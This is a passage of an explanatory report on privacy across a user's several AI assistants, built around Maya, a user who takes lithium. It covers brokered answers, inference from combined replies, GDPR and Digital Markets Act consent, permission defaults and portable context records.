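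Some newer systems make this prediction on the user's own device. *Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that send screen contents to a remote model. In the paper's example, someone asks for help with an email while a notification on the same screen shows a login code. A small local model scores every item for sensitivity and for necessity to the task. The software then removes unnecessary items, replaces necessary but sensitive details with placeholders, and keeps the rest. Yu and colleagues report that this substantially reduced irrelevant sensitive information in tests on shopping, Reddit and Gmail screens, though they had added the sensitive items themselves.

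Maya's lithium is necessary and sensitive, so this method would replace it with a placeholder, and the fitness assistant would again lose the information it needs. The method works best when the sensitive fact is irrelevant, as the login code is. When the fact matters, the health assistant needs to replace it with something the other assistant can act on.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that sending less can even improve an answer. Their program starts with no history, adds one past record at a time and stops when another record no longer seems worth adding. It beat eight other methods of selecting history on all six tasks, though often narrowly. On one task its accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 67.1% for the next best method. The tasks tested how well a model predicted a user's choices and writing, so they provide no direct evidence about medical advice.

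### The brokered answer step by step

For Maya's running plan, a brokered answer, which gives a conclusion without the record behind it, could work as follows.

1. The fitness assistant sends its draft plan to the health assistant, identifies itself and states its purpose, which is to check the plan for medical risks. It does not ask which medicines she takes.
2. The health assistant compares the sender, the purpose and the kind of question with the permissions Maya has given. It would refuse the same request from her work assistant.
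3. If the request passes, the health assistant checks the plan against her medicines and blood tests. This computation takes place within the health domain, and the record stays there.
4. The health assistant replies with the warnings that the fitness assistant needs to correct the plan, and nothing about her diagnosis or dose.
5. It logs the time, the sender, the stated purpose and the reply, so that Maya can see what it disclosed and withdraw permission.

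The second step can check only the purpose that the fitness assistant states, so Maya also needs an enforceable promise about how the data will be used later. The reply still counts as health data, so the company needs her explicit consent to receive it. The log is also sensitive and should be kept in the health domain with a deletion date.

The fitness assistant cannot check the medication list for errors, but a reply could include the date the list was last updated. This would reveal little and would help the fitness assistant avoid relying on a list that nobody has checked for two years.

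A similar design exists for assistants that belong to different people. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) presents CONCORD, a system in which each assistant records only its owner's half of a conversation. When an assistant misses something, such as the time of a meeting, it sends a narrow question to the other person's assistant. That assistant can reveal the answer, hide part of it, ask its owner or stay silent, depending on how close the two people are and how sensitive the answer would be.

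In tests on artificial dialogues, CONCORD shared information in 86% of cases where sharing was appropriate and withheld it in 97% of cases where it was not. One comparison system withheld information almost as reliably, at 94%, but shared it in only 12% of the cases where it should have. The two would have scored about equally if the tests had counted only leaks, even though the comparison system would have been nearly useless to Maya. A later section covers tests of what models disclose.

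CONCORD's disclosure rules, however, would suit her badly. They let an assistant tell intimate contacts anything, but bar it from telling professional contacts anything of medium or high sensitivity. Her sister's assistant could learn that she takes lithium, but her doctor's could not. Contextual integrity would often require the opposite, because people routinely tell doctors things they keep from their families. A health assistant should therefore decide what to share based on the recipient's role and the purpose, with closeness as one consideration at most.

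Someone also has to run the checks. In December 2025, participants at a privacy hackathon organised by OpenAI (2026) proposed a control layer on the user's device, with permissions tied to particular purposes. It could block an agent's request or return made-up data. A false birthday might be a good response to a shop that doesn't need the real one, but falsely telling the fitness assistant that Maya takes no medicines would be worse than refusing to answer, because the assistant would treat the plan as safe. If Maya held her own record, an option discussed in a later section, it would need similar checks.

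### What the answers reveal together

Each of Maya's warnings is fairly common, but the combination is unusual. Doctors tell many people to avoid ibuprofen, for instance because of kidney disease or a stomach ulcer. They often tell people with kidney or heart disease to eat less salt. Far fewer things would explain advice to avoid ibuprofen and also not to cut down on salt, and taking lithium is one of them.

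Suppose a fitness company has 10,000 users, 50 of whom take lithium. It receives the ibuprofen warning for those 50 and for 1,500 others, so a user with that warning has about a 3% chance of taking lithium. Suppose the warning about cutting salt also applies to all 50 lithium users, but to only 50 of the other 1,500. A user with both warnings then has a 50% chance of taking lithium, compared with 0.5% for a user picked at random.

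The sensitivity c(S) in the formula therefore has to include what a recipient could work out from the whole set. Adding up a score for each warning would underestimate that sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues tested a related risk by asking two other models to guess the original details from the shortened messages. The models recovered 5.6% to 14.9% of the details that the software had made vaguer, depending on the dataset, but only 2.7% to 7.7% of those it had deleted. A brokered answer resembles the vaguer version because it has to keep some of the original meaning to be useful.

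The health assistant could reveal less by replying only "yes" or "no" to a complete plan, since a "no" might refer to Maya's knees, her heart or her medicines. But the fitness assistant would probably revise the plan and ask again, first with more salt, then with shorter runs, then without ibuprofen. In principle, k yes-or-no answers can distinguish between 2^k possibilities, so 12 well-chosen questions could pick out one medicine from 4,096. An assistant that keeps adjusting a plan until it gets a "yes" will gather much of the same information without anyone intending it.

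Changes in the replies are revealing too. If the salt warning disappeared in March, the fitness company could infer that Maya had stopped taking the drug, which she may not have told her family. A refusal can also reveal information if the health assistant refuses only when the records contain something sensitive. It should therefore refuse all questions outside the agreed purpose in the same way, whatever the person's records contain.

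One possible defence is differential privacy, which adds random changes to released data to limit what anyone can infer from it. *Profile-DP* (2026) applies this to personal profiles that a user partly shares with a language model. It also protects a shared field that would strongly indicate a withheld one, as a prescription indicates a diagnosis. In tests, its best-performing version kept 89% of the values that users were willing to share, and its measured disclosure never exceeded 35%. A method that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% of those values.

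Those limits weaken with use. *Profile-DP* acknowledges that several weaker clues can still reveal a withheld fact, and that each new release adds to the total loss of privacy. Random changes are also a poor fit for medical warnings, because an error that removed the ibuprofen warning could put Maya in hospital, whereas a small error in a record of someone's taste in films does no harm.

For her, simpler precautions are probably better. The health assistant could send the warnings once and repeat the same reply until her treatment changes. It could also limit how many variations of a plan the fitness assistant may test, and check the log for long runs of similar questions. None of this prevents the company from guessing from the first reply that she takes lithium, so the request for her consent should include this risk.

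### Needs that nobody foresaw

The formula assumes that the health assistant can estimate U(S) before it shares anything. That is possible for a running plan, where the main dangers are well known, but much harder when an agent works out what it needs as it goes. *Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025), a paper for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, gives the example of a business that asks an agent to forecast six months of sales. The agent may decide that it needs the last two years' figures and, if those contain errors, look in other documents that nobody could have listed at the start.

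Maya faces the same problem if something unexpected happens on a run. Suppose she tells her fitness assistant that her hands are shaking and she feels sick. The warnings it has about salt and ibuprofen were enough to write her plan, but they don't cover tremor and vomiting, which can be early signs of lithium toxicity. It might tell her to rest and eat something. If it had been told that she takes lithium, it would be more likely to tell her to get medical help.

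The health assistant could warn the fitness assistant about those symptoms in advance, but this would make lithium even easier to guess. Alternatively, the fitness assistant could send a new request whenever Maya reports feeling ill. This discloses less in an ordinary week, but it works only if the fitness assistant recognises the symptoms as a reason to ask and the health assistant is available to answer. For drugs with dangerous side effects, a standing rule to ask about any new symptom seems better than relying on the fitness assistant to recognise which symptoms matter.

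Other facts have no obvious use until a particular question arises. The formula would rightly exclude her sister's illness from a running plan, but if Maya later asked her health assistant about inherited risks, that illness could be among the most useful facts her companion holds. The companion can leave the message where it is until then, but the health assistant may not know to ask for it.

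## Consent to sharing across parts of life

Maya could skip all these separate disclosures by pressing a button marked "Connect everything", which would let her five assistants read each other's data from then on. Some people would gladly press it. A company that relied on that click would almost certainly not have her valid consent under the GDPR.

### What makes consent valid

The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Article 7 lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. The company must be able to prove that it obtained consent. For health and other special category data, the consent must also be explicit. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation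 2016/679* (2020) explain how to apply these conditions.

Consent is free only if Maya can refuse without losing out. The European Commission gives the example of an online film service that asks for customers' sexual orientation or political beliefs. Customers may think they have to answer to get their films, so their consent is "tied" and invalid. A companion that refused to talk to Maya until she connected her bank account would have the same problem, because it can hold a conversation without her bank statements. The company could not rely on a competitor offering a similar companion without that condition, because the EDPB counts only an equivalent service from the same company.

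A company may still ask for data that a feature needs. In one of the EDPB's examples, a maker of custom ski goggles asks short-sighted customers for their prescriptions. Their consent can be free, since anyone who prefers not to share can buy goggles with standard lenses. A fitness company could similarly offer Maya a choice between a plan checked against her medicines and a standard plan clearly marked as unchecked. It could not deliberately make the standard plan worse to push her towards sharing.

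Consent is specific if a person can accept one purpose and refuse another. The nearest example to pooling in the guidelines is a landowner who needs permits from two public authorities. The authorities ask to merge her files to avoid duplicate paperwork, and promise to handle the applications separately if she refuses. She can consent freely because the request covers one merger for one purpose, and she can still get her applications processed without it. "Connect everything", by contrast, covers every purpose that any of the five companies has now or adds later.

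For her consent to be informed, Maya needs to know at least who will use the data, what kind of data it is, what it is for, and that she can change her mind. If several companies want to rely on the same consent, the request has to name each of them, so the button could not cover an assistant she installs next year. The button also never mentions health, so consent given through it is not explicit about health. The EDPB suggests a clear statement with "yes" and "no" boxes, or a two-step check in which the person replies "I agree" and then confirms through a link.

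These conditions restrict what a company may claim Maya agreed to, because when she presses the button she cannot know what the combined records will reveal. They may seem paternalistic, which is a reasonable objection since she is an adult who could publish her diary tomorrow, but they leave her free to disclose the same facts to all five programs herself. The other principles still apply after she consents. The EDPB points out that consent does not justify collecting data that the purpose doesn't require, so even a perfectly worded request would not entitle the fitness company to her whole health record.

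### When one company owns the services

Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to get a user's consent before it combines personal data from a core service, such as a search engine or social network, with data from its other services or from other companies. It also needs consent to use that data in another service that it provides separately. The gatekeeper must give the user a specific choice, and her consent must meet the GDPR's standard. If she refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year. It cannot rely on a contract or its own legitimate interests instead of consent.

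In September 2023, the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as the first gatekeepers. It didn't designate any virtual assistants, although the Act lists them among the services it can cover. Article 5(2) can still apply to an assistant that uses data from a designated service, as Google's Gemini does when it uses a person's Search and YouTube history. The rule doesn't apply to a company that isn't a gatekeeper, however much data its assistant combines.

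Two months earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on pooling in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had barred Facebook from requiring people who used the network to let it combine their data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites. Meta argued, among other things, that combining the data gave people a consistent and seamless experience across its services. The court doubted that this made the combination necessary, because people can use each service without the others.

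The court held that a dominant company can obtain valid consent, but that its dominance makes that consent harder to prove. Users must be able to refuse unnecessary processing without giving up the service, and Meta must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Users must also be able to give or refuse consent separately for data from outside Facebook.

A provider of an integrating assistant could make the same argument about a seamless experience. Its argument would be stronger than Meta's if Maya had asked for the combination, for example by telling the assistant to plan her budget around her shifts, but no stronger if the provider had combined everything in advance in case she asked.

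Meta acted on the court's remark about a fee. From November 2023, it asked EU users of Facebook and Instagram to either pay a monthly subscription or consent to personalised advertising. On 23 April 2025, the Commission fined it €200 million for breaching Article 5(2), because users could not choose a version that used less of their data but was otherwise equivalent. The fine covered the period from March 2024 until November 2024, when Meta added a free option with less personalised advertisements.

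*Why is Meta offering cheaper and simpler "pay or consent" in the UK?*, a blog post that sympathises with Meta, describes the revised version. Users first choose whether to pay, and those who don't can then ask for less personalisation in return for occasional advertising breaks that they cannot skip. Meta challenged the fine in court. In December 2025, the Commission announced that from January 2026 Meta would give EU users a new choice between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertisements and sharing less for more limited personalisation.

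British users have only two options, to pay or accept personalised advertising. The ICO (2025) nevertheless welcomed the change, because Meta had previously made targeting part of its standard terms, which the regulator considered contrary to UK law. The blog post infers that the ICO agrees with Meta that the GDPR requires no third option. That may be right, but the Commission fined Meta under the Digital Markets Act, which does not apply in Britain, so the difference between the regulators' responses does not settle what the GDPR requires.

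### 120 decisions

Specific consent protects Maya from vague requests, but the number of requests could overwhelm her. Each of her five assistants could send data to the other four, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of sender and recipient. Deciding separately on six facts for each pair would take 20 × 6 = 120 decisions. If she also had to decide separately for each of three purposes, and for sharing that lasts a month or a year, she would face 720 decisions, which would take two hours at ten seconds each. A sixth assistant would raise the original 120 decisions to 180.

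When people get too many consent requests, they stop reading them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) calls this click fatigue and says companies are responsible for finding a solution.

Most of the 120 decisions do not need a question at all, because a few protective defaults can answer them.

| Default, added to those above it | Decisions left |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Nothing goes to the work assistant | 96 |
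| Her sister's illness goes nowhere | 80 |
| No assistant passes on what it received from another | 16 |

Five of the remaining 16 are clearly useful. Her lithium can go to the fitness assistant, her diagnosis to the companion, her spending and night shifts to the health assistant, and her job search to the money assistant. If the other 11 stay off until she turns them on, she has five questions to answer. The law favours such defaults, because a company needs no consent to leave data where it is, and a box it has ticked in advance never counts as consent.

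These defaults would also block some good uses. For instance, the fitness assistant could plan easier runs after night shifts, but the data flow it would need is among the 11 blocked. Maya therefore needs a way to allow a flow when a reason for it arises.

### Asking later, expiry and standing preferences

One way to get consent is to ask when the information is needed. When Maya requests a running plan, the fitness assistant could ask whether it may check the plan against her medicines. She would see at once what the information is for, which is hard to explain on a sign-up page. But she may agree just to get her plan. This method also depends on her being well enough to answer sensibly.

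Permissions that expire deal with a different problem, which is that people forget what they have allowed. An expiry date suits the permission to share her job search, because the money assistant has no reason to plan for a gap in income once she has a new job. It works badly for the permission to share her lithium use, because if that lapsed unnoticed after 12 weeks, the fitness assistant's next plan might recommend less salt. The assistant should ask her to renew the permission before it writes another plan.

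A standing preference is a rule that a person states once and their software then attaches to every request. Do Not Track, an earlier version sent by web browsers, failed because companies could ignore it. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, sends websites an instruction not to sell or share a visitor's data. Californian law requires businesses to follow it and will require every browser to offer it from 2027.

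Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, tried to extend this idea to AI agents. A browser sends all of a person's requests, so it can attach the signal to each one. But an AI agent booking a trip may pass the traveller's name to a travel agent's software, which passes it to a hotel's, and the traveller deals directly only with the AI agent. The main protocols for these exchanges have no field for privacy preferences, so the researchers put the signal in a general metadata field and built eight prototypes.

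In one prototype, a patient asks what a blood-pressure reading means. Without the signal, the conversation also goes to an analytics log, a set of training data and a drug-advertising platform. With the signal, all three uses stop and the patient gets the same answer, since none of them helped to produce it. Obeying a signal is also easy when the same team has written both the sender and the recipient. In another prototype, an agent researched a phone. The publishers that honoured the signal stopped logging the agent's visits, but the AI provider's own log was basically unchanged.

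Another prototype has a drawback that matters more to Maya. A user mentions being vegetarian and on a tight budget, then asks about restaurants in a later session. Under the strictest setting, the assistant has discarded the first session, so the user has to repeat both facts or accept worse suggestions. Kochar and colleagues conclude that such controls often don't have to make an agent much less useful. That is convincing for advertising and training, but less so for memory, where the stored fact improves the answer. Maya's signal would need to allow the use of information about medicines for safety checks and forbid every other use.

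Existing products offer much less than this. The team reviewed the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies, with help from a language model whose results they checked. For 14 of the 29 products where the question applied, the documentation described a way to refuse the sale or sharing of data for advertising. Only 6 of the 30 let users refuse to have people read their conversations. Only 40% of the settings had a documented default, so users often could not tell what would happen if they did nothing. The review covered documentation for users in the United States, and the team did not test whether the settings worked.

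### What users say they want

Two small studies from 2026 asked people about controls of this kind. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Six first described giving an instruction, such as asking for text that works with a screen reader, instead of a diagnosis. This resembles a brokered answer, except that the user leaves out the diagnosis themselves.

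Seven participants welcomed the assistant's memory because it saved them from repeatedly explaining their disability. But stored facts also turned up where they did not belong. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Afterwards, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap.

The participants disagreed about the remedy. Eight discussed a control that would let users choose, for each message, whether the assistant remembered it, and four of them did not want it. One said that nobody can define in advance when a fact will become relevant. Another wanted the assistant to remember everything as long as nobody else could open the account, and a third did not want it to remember anything. The most widely supported idea was a visible record of what the assistant stores and uses. All five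 people who discussed it liked it.

They also differed over whom they thought they were telling. Six thought mainly of the assistant, and found it easier to talk to than people because it would not judge them. Three thought mainly of the company behind it and disclosed less. A request worded "share with your fitness assistant" encourages people to think of the assistant rather than the company, which is a good reason for the law to require that such requests name the company.

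In the other study, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that used a model to draw inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States from their chat histories. The users rated 215 of these inferences. On a five-point scale, their average comfort was 3.75 if the AI platform used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on their behalf. Fourteen of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were most protective of inferences about relationships and least protective of those about interests.

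Some people wanted to approve every action by an outside tool, which Monteiro and colleagues warn could become an unbearable burden. Others wanted an inference that was useful for one task to expire when that task ended.

The score of 2.34 is the nearest available measure of how people feel about one assistant informing another, but it probably understates Maya's comfort. Participants rated unnamed tools, and one had to ask what a third-party tool was, whereas Maya chose her fitness assistant herself. Both studies had small samples of people fairly experienced with technology, and neither observed whether participants would use the controls they asked for. The results still support a few broad permissions with a visible record over a switch on every message. They are also a reason not to make the protective defaults hard to change. Taheri and colleagues point out that weaker memory is hardest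 on people who type slowly or are tired of explaining themselves.

### The UK regulators' expectations

In November 2026, the ICO set out its initial expectations for consumer AI agents. Malcolm writes that companies must build privacy into these products from the start, give people meaningful control and be able to show continuously that they comply with the law. The ICO says it will act against companies that rush products to market without such controls.

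The ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, have also jointly advised users to start with the most limited mode, check whether a permission is for one task or ongoing, and review their permissions regularly. They add that users need not connect every account the agent suggests. This is sensible advice, but it leaves much of the work to Maya, who would have to repeat it for each of her five assistants.

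Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme for its Muse agent. The ICO says this will let it examine the technology, users' experience and their feedback as the product develops. A regulator that sees problems early can ask for changes before millions of people have set their permissions. But the ICO's announcement does not specify what Meta will report or how often, and Meta can presumably leave the scheme because it is voluntary. The ICO keeps its ordinary legal powers whether or not Meta stays.

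### Maya's sister

The ICO told Meta before the launch that the wider public, as well as users, must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. It is hard to see how Maya's sister could do so, because she has no account with the companion. Maya's consent covers only data about Maya, so any explicit consent to use data about her sister's illness has to come from her sister.

Maya's doctor may write "sister has bipolar disorder" in her medical notes because the GDPR has an exception for care by professionals who are bound to secrecy. A consumer app with no such professional cannot use that exception. Read strictly, however, the GDPR's restriction on health data would also catch every email provider, since they all store messages about other people's illnesses. Companies can answer that they only handle these messages on the user's behalf. That argument is plausible when the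 companion summarises the sister's message at Maya's request, but much weaker when it saves the illness as a fact for later use. The Irish regulator has already rejected training models on such messages.

The companion should therefore read the message when Maya asks and save nothing from it. If the illness becomes relevant to Maya's care, she can ask her sister for permission to share it. Her sister might let Maya tell a doctor but not an app. Removing the sister's name would do little to protect her privacy, because "a sibling with bipolar disorder" still identifies her if Maya has only one sibling.

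### Withdrawal after the facts have spread

Suppose Maya lets the fitness company receive her lithium entry in March and withdraws her consent in June. The company's use of the entry before June remains lawful. The company must then stop using the entry, and the GDPR also requires the company to erase it unless there is another legal basis for keeping it.

By June, the fact has probably spread beyond the original entry. The assistant may have a summary that says "avoids ibuprofen, keeps salt steady, probably has a mood disorder", which would remain if the original entry were deleted. To find it, the company needs a record of which sources went into each summary. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that keeps such a record, linking every inference to the messages behind it. The company could then discard the affected summary and write a new one from the remaining sources. That is safer than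 deleting the word "lithium", because the reference to a mood disorder would remain. If Maya had also told the assistant about a stomach ulcer, the new summary would rightly keep the warning about ibuprofen.

A trained model has no such links. This is a good reason to keep shared health data out of training altogether, because a right to withdraw does little to protect people if the company cannot honor it.

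Withdrawing consent can also have medical consequences. Without the lithium entry, the fitness assistant may go back to recommending less salt. The company should tell Maya once, in plain language, that it no longer checks her plans against her medicines. Repeated warnings would make it harder to withdraw consent than to give it.

### Pressure from employers and insurers

Maya's employer might offer a wellness programme that connects her work and health assistants. The EDPB thinks employees are rarely free to refuse such a request, because they fear the consequences, so an employer can rely on consent only in exceptional cases where refusing has no adverse effect. Its example is a film crew in the office, where staff who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day. It is hard to see how an employer could protect Maya in the same way if she declined to share her psychiatric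 record, because her manager would know that she had declined and might wonder why.

Insurers are harder to judge because they can present the pressure as a discount. The guidelines allow some incentives: a shopper who stops sharing her preferences may lose personalised offers, but a bank may not raise its fees when a customer refuses to let other companies use her payment details for marketing. The difference between a lost discount and a higher fee can disappear over time.

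Suppose an insurer has 100 customers. Eighty cost it £400 a year each and 20 cost it £900, so it charges everyone the average of £500. It then offers a price of £400 to people whose health data shows that they are low-risk, and all 80 accept. The insurer now has to charge the remaining 20 their full cost of £900. If Maya is one of them, keeping her data private costs her £400 a year more than before, although nobody has forced her to share it. The EDPB counts substantial extra costs as a sign that consent is not free, so consent that was valid in the scheme's first year could become invalid as more people joined. Individual consent cannot prevent these price rises, because each customer who accepts makes refusal more expensive for the others. Limits on which data insurers may use would protect Maya better.

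### Deciding in advance, and emergencies

While she is well, Maya could agree to share more data during an episode. For her agreement to be specific, it should name the signs of an episode, the data to be shared, who receives it and what should happen in response. For example, she might decide that if she sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights and her spending doubles, the health assistant should ask how she is, and message her sister if she does not reply within a day.

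The difficulty comes if she is manic and orders the assistant to stop. She knew the pattern of her illness when she made the plan, and she made it for exactly this situation. The company still has to stop, because Article 7 allows her to withdraw consent "at any time", with no exception for an earlier promise. A company is also badly placed to judge whether she still has the capacity to decide, and a rule that let it overrule her would also apply when she is well and simply annoyed.

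Maya can still arrange some protection that doesn't depend on overruling her. The assistant could send her sister a short message every Sunday saying that the monitoring is on. If Maya switched it off, the messages would stop, and her sister would know to call. In England and Wales, Maya can also give someone she trusts a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, which lets that person make decisions for her if she loses the capacity to make them herself.

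In an emergency, the law may not require consent. If Maya collapses on a run and cannot speak, the exception for vital interests allows an assistant to tell the ambulance crew that she takes lithium. It does not justify opening the rest of her record, because the crew has no use for her job search or bank statements. If she is conscious and able to decide, they should ask her. The simplest preparation is an emergency entry on her phone's lock screen, listing her medicines and a number to call. She can write it herself, and it works even if none of her five assistants is running.

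## Context records that a person carries between assistants

The emergency entry on Maya's lock screen works because she writes it once and any ambulance crew can read it. A portable context record, which the user controls, works the same way for AI assistants. Without one, she has to tell each assistant that she takes lithium, and update each one if her doctor changes the drug.

### What goes into the record

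To use an entry such as "takes lithium", an assistant needs information about how reliable the entry is and which uses are permitted. Each entry therefore has labels for both, as in this invented extract from Maya's record.

| Entry | Source and date | Domain | Allowed use | Review or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes lithium | Clinic, 3 March | Health | Checking exercise and diet plans | Review after six months |
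| Prefers morning runs | Maya, 10 January | Fitness | Any training plan | None |
| Is looking for a new job | Maya, 2 April | Work | Planning for a gap in income | When she starts a new job |
| May be sleeping too little | Companion's inference, 20 April | Health | Asking Maya how she is | After seven days |

The domain label shows which part of a person's life a fact belongs to, but the fact's allowed use has to determine who may read it. For example, Maya's job search belongs to the work domain, but her employer's assistant should not see it.

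The entry in Maya's record about sleeping too little is an inference her companion made. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls for strictly separating facts that users declare from inferences that models draw. Users should be able to see and correct the inferences, because otherwise a temporary state can become a lasting description of the person. If Maya's health assistant copied the sleep entry in April without the label marking it as an inference, it might still be treating her as an insomniac in the autumn.

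Labels help only if the entry is right. The workshop report illustrates a portable health record with an invented boy, Ethan, whose vaccination profile is marked "confirmed" and was last updated on 2 February 2026. The profile also lists a flu vaccination on 12 October 2026. This is presumably a slip, and simple software could catch it by comparing the dates. A plausible error would be harder to catch, such as a record that still lists a medicine Maya stopped taking last month.

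Maya could keep the record on her phone, where no other company needs to hold the full set, but assistants can't reach it when the phone is off. A host is always available, but it is one more company with her diagnosis and an attractive target for thieves. Local storage can also be less private than it sounds because, as Stanford HAI notes, most memory systems now in use rely on outside models to summarise, filter and retrieve their contents. Stanford HAI suggests that local models should handle the sensitive work and call on larger ones only with the user's explicit permission.

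### One request from start to finish

Suppose Maya asks her fitness assistant in May for a summer running plan. The assistant connects to her record with a permission token she has issued. In its request, it states a purpose (checking a running and diet plan), a scope (medicines and medical conditions that affect exercise) and a duration (this plan only).

In the Stanford design, a policy service first checks that the token is valid and compares the request with Maya's permissions. She has let the fitness company use her medicines for plan checks but has not given it access to her diagnosis, so the service limits the request to medicines. Another program, the router, then selects the entries relevant to the plan and removes details such as her dose and the name of her clinic.

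The permission check should come before the search. The router is likely to use a language model, which will sometimes make mistakes about what is relevant. If it searched the whole record and then filtered the results, one mistake could release her diagnosis. A router that never receives the diagnosis cannot disclose it directly, although the name of the drug may still reveal it.

The reply might consist of the lithium entry, the date Maya's clinic confirmed it and the one use she allows. She could instead choose a brokered answer containing only the warnings about salt, fluids and ibuprofen. Either reply is partial, and the fitness assistant must be told so. Otherwise it might treat the reply as complete and assume that she has no heart condition. But a note saying "one entry withheld" would reveal to the company that she is keeping something back. The record should therefore attach the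 same sentence to every reply, stating that the reply may be incomplete.

The record then logs each disclosure and its recipient. If Maya's doctor replaces lithium with another drug in July, Maya corrects the entry, and the log shows which companies to notify. If she revokes the permission instead, the token stops working and the company's next request fails. The company still has any copy it made in May until it erases it.

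### How the designs differ

Solid, a project led by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, is the oldest of the main designs. Each person keeps data in an online store called a "pod", and apps ask for permission to read or write particular files in it. Permissions for whole files suit a calendar or a photo album better than a question such as "does anything about her health affect this plan?", because the answer may be one line in a large file. Stanford HAI attributes the limited use of pods to the difficulty of hosting one, an immature app ecosystem and weak support for setting permissions in ordinary language.

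Shah, South and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, designed the Human Context Protocol around language models. People state their preferences in ordinary language, and a server passes them to whichever chatbot they use. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol*, describes three tools the server gives the chatbot: one defines how the record organises preferences, one searches them, and one updates them. The server works the same way whatever chatbot or memory software is connected, so Maya could replace either.

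Writing a sentence is much less work than sorting files, but sentences can be vague. Maya and her employer would interpret "share my health information with people who need it" very differently, so rules about sensitive facts still need fixed terms like those in Maya's table.

Puda, from the Japanese company SoftBank and several partners, lets users choose how much detail to disclose. A browser extension records the pages a person visits (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, *Puda*, 2026). Other software turns this history into three versions: a list of pages with summaries, a set of keywords, and a selection from a fixed list of categories. The keywords may include the name of an illness. The last version can contain only categories on the list, but a category about mental health would still be revealing.

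To measure how much personalisation each version loses, the study had eight people in Japan browse the web as 20 invented characters. An AI travel agent then planned trips for the characters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the plans from 1 to 5.

| What the travel agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 |
| Profile only (name, age, date of birth, gender and address) | 3.30 |
| Profile and choices from a list of 810 categories | 4.20 |
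| Profile and keywords, at the best setting | 4.27 |
| Profile and detailed browsing history | 4.32 |

Adding the detailed history to the profile raised the score by 1.02 points, and adding the categories instead raised it by 0.90, about 88% as much. Maeda and colleagues emphasise that the categories achieved 97.2% of the score for the detailed history, but the profile alone achieves 76% by that measure. Keeping 88% of the benefit is a good result for planning a holiday. However, the scores are rough, because the model that judged the plans also powered the travel agent, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of eight human raters (correlations of about 0.5).

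The prototype also gave less protection than the design is meant to give. The researchers designed the permission system but did not build it. A cloud model, GPT-5 nano, chose the categories, so it had to receive the detailed history. The researchers used it as a stand-in for future models that could run under the user's control.

A travel agent can work almost as well with "wine" as with the name of a vineyard, but the word "medication" would be no more useful to Maya's fitness assistant than a placeholder.

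*Learning Context* (Liu, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned record of a student's knowledge, misconceptions and motivation that follows the student between AI tutors. A new tutor would query the record through the Model Context Protocol and write back what it learned. Each entry has tags for its source, the student's consent and how long to keep it. Although the record is designed to be portable, the student doesn't hold it in the pilot, where it is stored on the teaching platform of OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks. The paper leaves open who should own it.

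The project's early experiments show a risk of letting every assistant write to the record. A model read 35 simulated tutoring sessions and tried to infer the student's characteristics. It identified the underlying misconception in 91.4% of cases but language proficiency in only 60%. If a tutor recorded both guesses with equal confidence, the next tutor would inherit the errors.

In another of these experiments, the model's choice of teaching strategies depended more on a student's favourite hobby than on the student's confidence in their own ability. This is a reason to send only relevant entries, even when the others are harmless.

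| Design | Who holds the record | What limits a reply | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | The user or a chosen host | Permissions on files | Working software, slow adoption |
| Human Context Protocol | The user, through a server | Permissions on preferences | Prototype |
| Puda | The user, on a device or private cloud | The level of detail the user picks | Prototype without the permission system |
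| Learner's record | The teaching platform, in the pilot | Structured extracts without direct identifiers | Pilot under way |
| Stanford workshop design | A store that the user governs | A permission check, then selection of the minimum | Architecture only |

### Export and import between chatbots

The tools available to most people in late 2026 were much simpler. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reported in October that most major chatbots let users download their conversations. Google and Meta accepted chat files from other services, while Anthropic's Claude accepted a summary of memories. Google was still promoting its import tool in November (Google, *ICYMI*, 2026).

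Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* explains that Gemini has no direct connection to other chatbots. To move her memories, Maya would copy a prompt from Gemini into ChatGPT, then paste the description of her that ChatGPT writes back into Gemini. Claude's import also works by copy and paste, according to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*.

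Gemini can also import full conversations, as a compressed file of up to 5 GB. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says the old service may need up to a day to prepare the file. Images and files from the old chatbot do not transfer, according to ETV Bharat's *Tired Of ChatGPT?* (2026).

The advantage of copy and paste is that Maya can read the summary and delete the line about her diagnosis before she passes it on. A reporter who tried this method for TechRadar's *'Sum up what you know about me'* received an "almost worryingly thorough list" of personal details. Maya could hardly check three years of full conversations in the same way, and they might include her sister's message.

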